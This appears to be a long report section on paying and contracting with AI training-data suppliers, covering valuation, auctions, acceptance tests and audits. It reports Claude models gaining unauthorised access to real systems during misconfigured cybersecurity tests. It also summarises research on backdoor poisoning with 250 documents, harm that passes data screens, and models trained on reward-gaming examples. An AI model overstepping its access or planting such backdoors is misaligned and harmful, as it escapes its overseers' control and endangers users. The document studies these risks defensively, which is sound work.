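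They prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to every name submitted and also stop suppliers from gaining through false names. They instead group copies and near-copies and calculate values for the groups. In experiments on artificial data, suppliers that submitted copies under false names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping doesn't detect a supplier that divides its data into parts with nothing in common. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, address that case by calculating a value for every item and adding up the values of each supplier's items, so the total doesn't depend on how anyone divides a fixed dataset. Their method needs far fewer test models than earlier methods, but the number still grows at least in proportion to the number of items.

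A developer with a few large suppliers can check who owns each company, so false names are a minor risk. Paraphrased copies are a greater risk, because a supplier can produce them cheaply with a language model and deliver them under its own name.

### Comparing suppliers with one another

*Peer prediction* pays suppliers according to how well their reports match or predict other suppliers' reports, so the buyer doesn't need to know the truth. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version. Each supplier receives a fixed amount minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between its report and an estimate based on the others' reports.

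Suppose four labelling firms rate how dangerous a set of chatbot answers is. A firm that spends *e* thousand dollars on the work produces a rating with a variance of 1/*e*, so more effort means less random error. The developer pays each firm

7 − 9 × (its rating − the average of the other three)²

thousand dollars. A firm chooses *e* to minimise its effort cost plus the expected penalty from its own errors, *e* + 9/*e*, which gives *e* = 3. If all four firms do this, the average penalty is 4, and each firm receives $3,000, exactly what it spent. If the others are honest, a firm can't gain by misreporting, because its honest rating is its best guide to theirs.

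A court can calculate the payment from the reports and the formula alone. But the formula measures agreement, which firms can reach without careful work. If all four firms decide to report a rating of 5, the gaps between their reports disappear and each collects $7,000 without doing the work.

Firms can make the same mistake without conspiring. Suppose all four start from the same chatbot's ratings, and the chatbot rates a certain kind of virology answer one point too low. The shared error cancels out in the comparison, so it costs them nothing. A firm that hired a virologist and corrected its rating would differ from the others by one point and lose an extra $9,000 on average, even though the developer most needs such independent judgement for safety. Safety ratings therefore qualify only where the firms' errors are largely independent. The developer could mix in answers that trusted experts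 have already rated, but it would then be paying for ground truth after all.

Westenbroek and colleagues identify another weakness when several buyers use such a rule. Once a supplier has done the work, it has no reason to give one buyer a worse reading than another, so its effort depends on the total of the buyers' penalties. Two developers could reach the necessary total of 9 with 8 and 1 or with 1 and 8, and each would like the other to pay more. The paper's model has either no stable outcome or infinitely many. The same problem could arise when a labelling firm serves five rival developers.

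### Buying data of unknown quality

All these methods pay for results after the developer has chosen its suppliers, but an auction can help it choose them. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies a buyer who wants to estimate a quantity, such as a population average, from data. Each supplier names a price per sample and states the variance of its samples, which measures how noisy they are. The buyer multiplies the two to get a price per unit of information and chooses the supplier with the lowest result.

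For example, supplier A charges $10 per sample with a variance of 2, for a score of 20. Supplier B charges $5 with a variance of 6, for a score of 30. A wins although its samples cost twice as much. The buyer pays A $15 per sample, the price at which A's score would equal B's, so A can't raise its payment by exaggerating its costs.

B could win by falsely claiming a variance of 1, which would lower its score to 5. It would then receive $20 per sample, and the buyer would order too few samples because it overestimated their precision. Hu and colleagues therefore test the delivered data against the claim and cancel the contract if the data fail. The test is lenient, so suppliers do best by slightly understating their quality and adding a small margin to their price. Both distortions shrink as the order grows.

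This auction selects good suppliers but doesn't make any supplier more careful, since the auction model treats quality as fixed. The auction also needs a single measure of quality that the buyer can estimate from the files. Variance works for repeated measurements of one quantity, but the buyer can't use it to estimate safety, because very precise data can still teach an AI model something dangerous.

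*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction for language-model data. The auction divides each supplier's price by its quality score and by an estimate of how much its data improve the model, then selects the suppliers with the lowest results. Suppliers can receive some of their payment as tokens that entitle them to future revenue in proportion to their quality-weighted contribution, which makes the scheme close to a revenue share with a built-in quality test.

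The proposal depends on an auditable quality score based on cleanliness, diversity, novelty and the richness of the accompanying records. A well-organised collection of new papers on dangerous viruses could score highly on all four. The developer could add a safety score, but would first have to solve the measurement problems that the auction design treats as already solved. The contribution estimates may come from influence functions, which have the weaknesses already described.

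### Paying for evidence

The newest proposal is to pay experts only for what they can prove. Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, models an expert who has a private opinion about, for example, whether a test question is sound. The expert can investigate further and may find proof that the question is sound or that it is flawed. Experts can hide proof but can't fabricate it. Zou shows that the buyer can do no better than to pay for proof alone, and nothing for the initial opinion or for an investigation that finds no proof.

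If proof that a question is sound earns the same reward as proof that it is flawed, an expert who thinks the question is 80% likely to be sound will look for proof of soundness, because that is four times as likely to exist. This works well when investigating takes little effort, because the expert searches thoroughly and a failure to find proof suggests that the question is flawed. When investigating takes a lot of effort, the expert searches less and the buyer learns little from a failure. The buyer then does better to reward only one kind of proof, even if it considers accepting a flawed question as bad as rejecting a sound one. Some experts will then look for evidence against their own first impression, and such evidence is more likely to change the buyer's decision.

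Zou's examples include the professional software developers OpenAI hired to review SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A later audit found many faults in the set. Zou doesn't discuss how OpenAI paid the developers. If it paid them by the hour or by the problem, they would have earned as much for approving a faulty problem as for reporting it.

For safety, a developer would probably reward proof of a flaw. A reviewer can show that an answer contains a working recipe for a poison, or that a grader accepts a cheating solution, and a neutral expert can confirm it. This method pays for safety more directly than any other in this section, but only one flaw at a time, since nobody can certify that a million documents contain nothing dangerous. The reward also has to go to someone other than the supplier, because a supplier could plant flaws in its own data and get paid for finding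 them.

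## Data defects that acceptance tests miss

An *acceptance test* is a check that the developer runs on the data, or on a model trained on them, before paying the supplier. It can catch common faults, such as wrong answers and missing files. It is much worse at catching faults that are rare, invisible in the data, or dependent on how the developer later uses the data. Many of the faults that matter most for safety are of these kinds.

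### Rare failures

Suppose a model trained on a supplier's data gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of questions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen questions all get safe answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* answers are safe, the developer can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. At that value, the chance of getting only safe answers is about 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

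A model that gives no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 questions could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million answers with no failures. Even at one in a million, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would give 100 dangerous answers a day.

Having experts review all three million answers at $200 each would cost $600 million. If an automatic grader screened the answers first and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the safe ones, experts would have about 3,000 to review, at a cost of $600,000. But even a very large test can miss defects if its questions don't resemble the ones people will ask, including people trying to cause harm.

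Rare failures also make a bonus for passing very expensive. Suppose extra care costs the supplier $200,000 and cuts the failure rate from two in a million to one in a million. In a test of 10,000 questions, a careful supplier has a 99% chance of a clean result, and a careless one 98%. The bonus would have to be about $20 million to make the extra care worthwhile.

### Poisoned documents

In *data poisoning*, someone adds training examples to teach a model unwanted behaviour. This often creates a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Random test questions will almost never contain the trigger, so even three million clean answers are little evidence against a backdoor.

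*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger datasets did not dilute the poison, although developers used to have some reason to think they would. The researchers, who included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

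In the largest dataset, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned. An inspector would have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software could pick out the gibberish in this experiment, but poisoned answers in normal prose would be harder to detect.

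The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage in fine-tuning, the stage that uses much of the labelling firms' work. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. They mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for such an attack, but say its feasibility is less well studied.

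The experiments used simple backdoors in models far smaller than the best current ones, and didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. If the result carries over, a supplier of 0.01% of the data could plant a backdoor as easily as a supplier of half of it. A revenue share based on volume would pay the small supplier so little that it would have almost nothing to lose.

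### Harmful data that look harmless

Reading every document would not help if the harm isn't visible in the text. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud et al. (2025). A "teacher" model told to love cats wrote continuations of number sequences. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the preference for cats too.

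Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard data checks would miss the subliminal learning signal. They found traces of it in the data's gradients, the changes that each example would make to a model's internal numbers, so a developer may eventually be able to detect it there.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters for purchased data. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect can sometimes cross between models but is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model. A labelling firm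 could meet that condition by accident if its contractors secretly used the developer's own chatbot to write their answers.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

Data that is harmless alone can also become harmful when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 number lists written by a teacher model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt used to generate them included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, written for other users by a model without the German instruction. This copy answered in German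 on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

A proposed explanation is that the first model's training data didn't show whether the teacher's habit went with the name or with the task of continuing number lists. The model mostly linked the habit to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists showed that the task doesn't call for German, so the name was the remaining explanation for the habit.

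The effect also occurred with misbehaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that encouraged this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When ordinary answers to similar tasks replaced 80% of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7%.

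In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned small models on data they had designed to be harmful, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in purchased data. They do show a conflict in paying suppliers for test scores. To measure one supplier's work, the developer should train the test model mainly on that supplier's data. But it has to train on the full mixture to find harm that appears only when data is combined, and then it can't easily tell which supplier is responsible.

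A supplier can also cause unexpected harm through ordinary bad work. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that tested only for refusals would accept the code. But the models misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, and the research programme MATS reports misaligned responses in as many as 50% of cases.

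### Data whose value depends on later training

Some data look bad at delivery but turn out to be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on the same amount of filtered web text. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the training data. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test (on a scale from 0 to 100) before and after two kinds of treatment. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and steering adjusts its internal activity while it generates text.

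| Pretraining data | No treatment | Preference training | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text only | 41.4 | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 | 2.6 |

A developer that ran this test straight after pretraining would reject the 4chan posts, while one that ran it after either treatment would want them. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress. With steering, however, the benefit shrank once 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan posts.

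*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also found that removing unsafe text can backfire. It measured how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. Immediately after safety training, a model with ordinary pretraining looked about as safe as a specially pretrained one. The difference appeared only after further training on harmless mathematics problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of the requests, and a model pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. The rate was 20.0% for a model whose pretraining data included unsafe text rewritten with context, examples of refusals, and explanations of why some behaviour is wrong.

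A model's inclinations also depend on the rest of its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models with 6.9 billion parameters written scenarios in which an AI system had to choose between two actions. A model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. But after the same post-training, the model trained with the added documents about badly behaved systems did better than the ordinary one.

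Timing complicates this further. Tice and colleagues found that bad documents could have a lasting effect if they appeared late in training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the best time to introduce safety data depends on how the developer runs the finished model. Introducing it midway through pretraining worked best for ordinary use, while starting at the beginning worked best with a method that steers the model away from unsafe text as it generates text.

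Evidence from image generators is less favourable to unsafe data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on collections in which up to 9.6% of the images were unsafe. On mostly adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% with the most. The percentage of unsafe images mattered more than their number, unlike in the backdoor experiments. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe, so a developer that tested only ordinary requests would have seen no difference. This is consistent with the 4chan result, because those language models also became more toxic before treatment.

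On this evidence, the benefit of filtering seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering gives durable protection against hazardous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model can't reproduce hazardous information it never learned, but may need to recognise abuse to avoid it. A contract that paid suppliers to minimise toxicity could therefore buy worse data. The supplier and developer also can't determine at delivery whether the filtering helped, because the developer may not have decided how it will train the model afterwards.

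### Annotators who use chatbots

A more ordinary problem is that people paid to write or label data let a chatbot do it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

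Fully automated responses seem to be less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the surveys on Mechanical Turk, with little sign of a wider problem. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes what may be the same study, in which the company's researchers compared 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Outside Mechanical Turk, they detected automated agents in at most 1% of responses. Prolific has a commercial interest in that finding. The finding is compatible with the 34% figure, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer is not an automated agent.

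Quality checks may not catch experts who submit a chatbot's answers as their own. Bradley says that when the researchers had AI agents take the survey, the agents matched or beat the average person on nearly every measure of quality. A developer that discarded the worst answers would mostly keep the agents' work. The answers might be correct, but the developer would be paying for expert judgement and getting text it could have generated itself. Any dangerous mistake the chatbot tends to make would also enter the training data under an expert's name.

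Simple inattention is easier to detect, but still expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. It still had to pay them, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

All these figures come from open platforms with short tasks. A labelling firm that interviews its lawyers may have fewer cheats. But a lawyer paid per answer, at a rate meant to work out at $400 an hour, also has more to gain from rushing than workers on those platforms do.

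Better evidence on incentives may come from an experiment registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which is due to run until December 31, 2026. The experiment separates automated respondents from human workers who use language models. It tests whether technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties reduce machine-written responses, and also varies base pay and bonuses. Because it concerns direct payments to workers, it won't show what happens when a labelling firm's owners receive a share of revenue and the workers don't.

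### Quality disputes and faulty environments

Outsiders can rarely settle disputes like the one over Scale AI, because they can't see the data the customer received. Faults in test tasks and environments are easier to confirm, because anyone with the files can rerun the tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, found faults that professional developers had missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

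Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the company discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

These environments were for evaluating models. A similar mistake in a training environment could be worse, because training would reinforce any use of the connection that raised the model's score. Checking the tasks and the grader might not reveal the mistake, since both could work correctly while the network settings were wrong.

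### Careless and malicious suppliers

A revenue share can influence a careless supplier, because dangerous failures eventually drive away the developer's customers. It has an advantage over an acceptance test here, since daily use puts a product through far more trials than any test does.

Suppose a model answers 10 billion questions a year, and better checking by the supplier would cut dangerous failures from two per million answers to one per million. That would prevent 10,000 failures a year. If each failure loses the developer $50 in revenue, preventing them would raise its annual revenue by $500,000. A test of 10,000 questions would almost certainly miss the improvement, but a supplier with a 1% share of revenue would earn $5,000 more a year on average. That is a tiny incentive, since $5,000 pays for only 25 expert reviews at $200 each.

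A malicious supplier is harder to influence because its reward comes from outside the contract. Suppose a hostile government offers a labelling firm $5 million to plant a backdoor. If discovery would cost the developer $100 million in revenue, a firm with a 1% share would lose $1 million, even if discovery were certain. The share would make the bribe slightly less attractive but wouldn't outweigh it. Losing all future business or going to prison would probably matter more.

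The saboteur could also be one of the firm's contractors, who has no share of the revenue to lose. The firm's owners do, so a revenue share might give them a reason to vet their staff more carefully. This could help a little against malice, but only if the owners expect someone to discover the backdoor and trace it to the firm.

Random sampling also works better against carelessness than against sabotage. A careless supplier's mistakes don't depend on the test, so a sample gives a fair estimate of how many there are, but a saboteur can put a defect where the developer is unlikely to look. Contractors who hide their use of chatbots are in between, because they don't intend harm but have a reason to learn what the checks detect.

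### Filtering and retraining

For common, visible faults, a developer can reasonably rely on filtering the data again, and retraining the model if something goes wrong, instead of relying on its suppliers. In the image experiments, removing all the images that one classifier flagged as unsafe (1.2% of the collection) cut unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6% with no measurable loss of quality.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged (14.7% of the collection), but a model trained on the remaining images still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. When they later trained this model on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points. A developer that filters well can therefore lose some of the benefit by later training on safe data.

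A small amount of good data added late in training can repair some bad tendencies. Tice and colleagues gave one model an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them about well-behaved AI systems. On multiple-choice questions after post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. Good answers to multiple-choice questions don't guarantee good behaviour in a long, realistic task.

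Adding clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples could create one when mixed with certain poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify each example's source, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing the data, though they haven't tested whether this works.

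Retraining from scratch would remove the effects of bad data if the developer could identify all of it. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost $80,000 at $4 an hour. Reflection's Beam used about 130 times as much computation, so repeating its pretraining would cost roughly $10 million at the same efficiency and would also take time. Faults in labelling data are usually much cheaper to fix, because the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages of training.

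But the developer first has to discover the problem and then work out which files to leave out. If its records show only that a batch came from a certain labelling firm, it may have to discard the whole batch to remove one contractor's answers. Discarding the batch may not be enough if the firm bought some of those answers from a subcontractor that also sells to others.

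## Contract terms for quality that cannot be verified

A court only has to verify the developer's revenue to enforce a revenue share. This keeps the contract simple but gives a small supplier little reason to take care. Firms in other trades add terms that depend on other facts, such as when a fault was discovered or whether a step took place. Most of the theory behind these terms is about manufactured parts, so applying it to training data is an extrapolation.

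### Deferred payment

*Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares two ways for a manufacturer to stop a supplier from adulterating its goods. The manufacturer can inspect the goods and pay at once if they pass, or it can defer payment for an agreed period and pay only if customers have discovered no adulteration by then. Of the two, only deferred payment can deter adulteration completely.

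A general weakness of inspection is that the buyer needs a reason to inspect. For the supplier that promised two lawyers' checks on each of 1,000 answers, suppose a $10,000 review would always reveal a missing second check, and that finding one would save the developer $500,000. The review is worthwhile only if the chance that the supplier skipped the check is at least 2%. If the supplier never skipped it, the developer would stop reviewing, and the supplier could then skip it without being caught. Some cheating therefore remains unless the contract requires the developer to review every batch.

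Suppose the batch costs $600,000 and faults surface at a steady rate. With deferred payment, the supplier does the second check if the payment at risk, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is at least the $200,000 it would save by skipping the check.

| Delay | Chance of discovery | Payment to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | $904,000 |
| 1 year | 39% | $508,000 |
| 2 years | 63% | $316,000 |

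A six-month delay is too short, because the developer would have to hold back more than the price. A one-year delay requires deferring most of the payment, and a two-year delay about half. *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* (Rui and Lai, 2015) likewise finds that deferring all or part of the payment can be best, depending on how severe the moral hazard is and how fast information accumulates.

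Delayed payment is expensive for a labelling firm with a payroll to meet. If the firm borrows at 15% a year and the developer could borrow at 5%, holding back $508,000 for a year adds about $51,000 to their combined interest costs. Babich and Tang list four factors that decide between deferred payment and inspection: this gap in borrowing costs relative to how quickly customers discover defects, the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy, the buyer's liability for bad goods, and how much the supplier saves by adulterating them.

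They find that deferral is preferable when the threat is low, meaning the supplier has little to gain from adulteration or the consequences are mild. This limits its use for safety, because the developer can withhold payment only after customers encounter the fault. Deferral is better suited to preventing wrong answers about tax than to preventing text that could help someone make a poison.

Babich and Tang also find that combining inspection with deferred payment does no better than using one of them alone. The combination may be more useful for data, because one batch can contain several kinds of fault. A developer could inspect for errors that a reviewer would notice in a day, and defer part of the payment to guard against errors that appear only in use.

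The court has to verify that an agreed kind of fault was found in the supplier's data before the payment due date. The developer has an incentive to claim it found such a fault just before it has to pay, so a neutral party should hold the money and judge the claim.

A revenue share is a form of deferred payment, but usually a weak deterrent to skipping checks. Suppose the developer would lose $5 million in revenue if the missing checks were discovered. A supplier with a 1% share would then lose $50,000, compared with $508,000 under the one-year deferral. With a 39% chance of discovery, the supplier's share would have to be about 10% to make skipping the checks unprofitable.

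The contract could instead cancel the rest of the supplier's share if a specified fault emerges. A supplier that expects $300,000 a year for three years would then have $600,000 at stake after the first year. A 39% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $236,000, enough to deter skipping. But the court would have to verify the fault as well as the revenue, so the contract would lose much of its simplicity.

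### Inspection with penalties

Baiman, Fischer and Rajan (2000), in *Information, Contracting, and Quality Costs*, study a supplier that spends money to prevent defects and a buyer that spends money to find them. Neither can see the other's effort. They prove that a contract can still produce the efficient outcome if a court can verify any one of the following:

- the supplier's preventive work
- the buyer's inspection work, together with either the defects that the inspection finds or those that emerge after sale
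- both the defects that the inspection finds and those that emerge after sale

The last option can work even though the court never sees either firm's effort. Suppose a defect in the data costs the developer $20,000 to fix before release and $120,000 if customers find it, and an efficient inspection catches 70% of defects. The average cost of a defect is then 0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 120,000 = $50,000. The contract makes the supplier pay $50,000 for every defect, whoever finds it.

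The supplier now bears the full average cost of its defects, so it takes the efficient amount of care. The developer gains $30,000 on a defect it catches and loses $70,000 on one it misses. The $100,000 difference equals what catching a defect saves, so the developer inspects efficiently too. If the supplier instead paid $120,000 for defects that customers found and nothing for the rest, the developer would lose money by catching a defect.

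This contract gives the developer a reason to invent defects, so the court must be able to check whether reported defects are real. Baiman and colleagues also examine what happens when the court can verify only that the buyer returned the goods, not what the inspection found. The supplier then spends less than the efficient amount on prevention, the buyer spends more on inspection, and total costs rise. Making the inspection result verifiable moves the supplier's spending closer to the efficient level and the buyer's further from it, but always improves the product. For data, a neutral laboratory could make test results verifiable by recording them.

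Data is harder to return than parts. The UN trade-law commission's *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (UNCITRAL, 2026), which governments are negotiating, would let a buyer that must return data erase its copy instead, provided the supplier can still use the data. But erasing the data does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. A contract should therefore forbid the developer to train on a batch before accepting it, except to train a test model that it must delete if it rejects the batch.

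### Sharing the cost of failures

Car makers sometimes share the cost of a recall with the supplier of a part. Chao, Iravani and Savaskan (2009), in *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts*, analyse two ways to do this. In one, the firms always investigate the cause and split the cost according to who was at fault. In the other, they investigate only some failures. Either can lead both firms to make the efficient effort, but selective investigation is more profitable for the manufacturer and for the two firms together.

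Making the firm at fault pay the full cost of a fault can lead to too much effort to prevent faults. Suppose that withdrawing and repairing a faulty AI model would cost $10 million, and that only the first serious fault triggers a withdrawal. If the data and the training each cause an average of 0.5 serious faults over the life of the contract, the chance of a withdrawal is 63%.

If better curation lowers the data's fault rate from 0.50 to 0.49, the two firms together save about $37,000 on average. The supplier saves about $50,000 if the firm at fault pays the full cost of a withdrawal. Part of that saving comes at the developer's expense, because when a fault in the data is avoided, a fault in the training sometimes causes the withdrawal later. If the firms always split the cost equally, the supplier saves only $18,500 and does too little curation. In this example, both firms have the right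 incentive if the one at fault pays 79% and the other pays 21%.

The calculation assumes that an investigation always identifies the right firm. If it is sometimes wrong, the blamed firm has to pay more than 79% of the cost to restore the incentive. At 79% accuracy, the blamed firm has to pay the whole cost, and below that no division of the cost is enough.

Developers will often be unable to trace a fault in an AI model accurately to the supplier whose data caused it. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that lets engineers isolate a failure in a conventional product. A developer that can afford to retrain the model without a suspect batch can check whether the fault disappears. But a fault that appears only when two suppliers' data are combined would disappear if the developer removed either batch. A developer relying on this test would blame both suppliers,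 although each one's data might be harmless alone.

If nobody can trace a fault to a particular supplier, the developer could hold all its suppliers responsible. Baiman, Netessine and Kunreuther (2012) call this a group warranty and compare it with paying for parts according to inspected quality. A group warranty removes the need for an investigation, but splitting a loss among ten suppliers weakens each one's incentive, just as splitting revenue does. If each supplier instead pays the full loss, the developer receives ten times what it lost and might welcome a failure.

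Makers of ordinary goods face the same difficulty. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Way to Fix the "One Bad Apple" Dilemma* describes research on untraceable goods that recommends more regulation by suppliers' home countries. For data, that would mean inspecting labelling firms where their contractors work, which may be far from the developer.

### Repeated dealing

A developer that can't prove poor quality in court can still stop buying from the supplier. Economists call an agreement that rests on the value of future business a *relational contract*. It requires only information the parties can observe, so a former contractor's private report that nobody did second reviews can be enough to end the relationship.

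Suppose a supplier earns a profit of 4 on each order, in thousands of dollars, and values each order at 90% of the one before it. Its future orders are then worth

4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.9³ + … = 36.

Skipping the checks on the current order saves the supplier 10. If the developer detects this with probability *d* and then never buys again, the supplier loses 36*d* on average. It therefore does the checks if 36*d* is at least 10, which requires *d* to be about 28% or more. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is 10.8 and the supplier does the checks, but at 20% the loss is only 7.2 and it skips them.

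The developer can make a weak threat effective by paying more. If the supplier's profit per order rises from 4 to 5.6, its future orders are worth about 50, and a 20% chance of losing them deters skipping. Slotnick and Sobel, in *Financial Incentives to Avoid Major Quality Problems in a Supply Chain*, compare a higher unit price with a lump sum that the buyer pays if no major defect appears, and derive an optimal policy that uses only one of the two. The higher price is easier to enforce in court because nobody has to prove whether a defect occurred.

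Relational contracts are fragile when demand is uncertain, as it often is for training data. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance after each order that the developer will no longer need this type of data. Future orders are then worth only 17, and the developer would have to detect skipping 59% of the time.

Wrongly dropping honest suppliers also weakens the threat of being dropped. If the developer makes this mistake after 5% of orders, the relationship is worth about 25 to an honest supplier. Skipping the checks raises the chance of losing it from 5% to 30%, an expected loss of only 6.2. Small samples of answers can easily produce a 5% false-alarm rate.

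An unwritten bonus for careful work also depends on the developer keeping its promise, which it will do only if losing the supplier would cost it more than the bonus. A developer with many interchangeable suppliers can credibly threaten to drop any of them, but its promise of a bonus is less credible. A developer also has little reason to drop a supplier for careless filtering if most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

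### Audits, records and attested pipelines

A contract can require particular steps and pay for evidence that the supplier took them. Montinaro (2024), in *Responsible data sharing for AI*, argues that this suits training data because their quality results from choices made during collection and processing. She suggests terms on traceability, documentation and technical standards, backed by internal audits or reports, penalties and the right to terminate. The supplier may also have to monitor its subcontractors.

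Audits deter more when they are spread over many answers. Suppose an auditor can tell whether a second lawyer checked any given answer. The supplier saves $200,000 by skipping these checks, so if there is a 10% chance that the auditor examines the whole batch, the penalty for skipping has to be $2 million. A small firm may be unable to pay that, and many courts reduce or refuse to enforce penalties disproportionate to the loss.

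If the auditor instead always examines 20 of the 1,000 answers at random, a $200,000 penalty is enough. A supplier that skips half the checks is almost certain to pay it. One that skips 10% of the checks saves $20,000 but has an 88% chance of paying the penalty, so on average it loses even more than the supplier that skips half. At $200 per answer, the audit costs $4,000.

The auditor's evidence is the weak point, because payroll records, software logs and interviews can show that a lawyer opened and approved an answer, but not that the lawyer thought about it. An auditor would suspect a lawyer who approved a long answer after ten seconds, but not one who left the file open for half an hour without reading it.

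Provenance (origin) records are more useful if someone creates them at the time and can't change them later. A supplier can compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hash to a neutral party. This proves that the file existed in that form when the party received the hash, but not that its named author wrote it.

In an *attested pipeline*, the supplier runs an agreed program, such as a filter for hazardous text, in a protected part of a processor. The processor then signs a record containing hashes of the program, its input and its output. Someone who trusts the chip maker can check the signature without seeing the data, so a court could verify that the agreed program ran.

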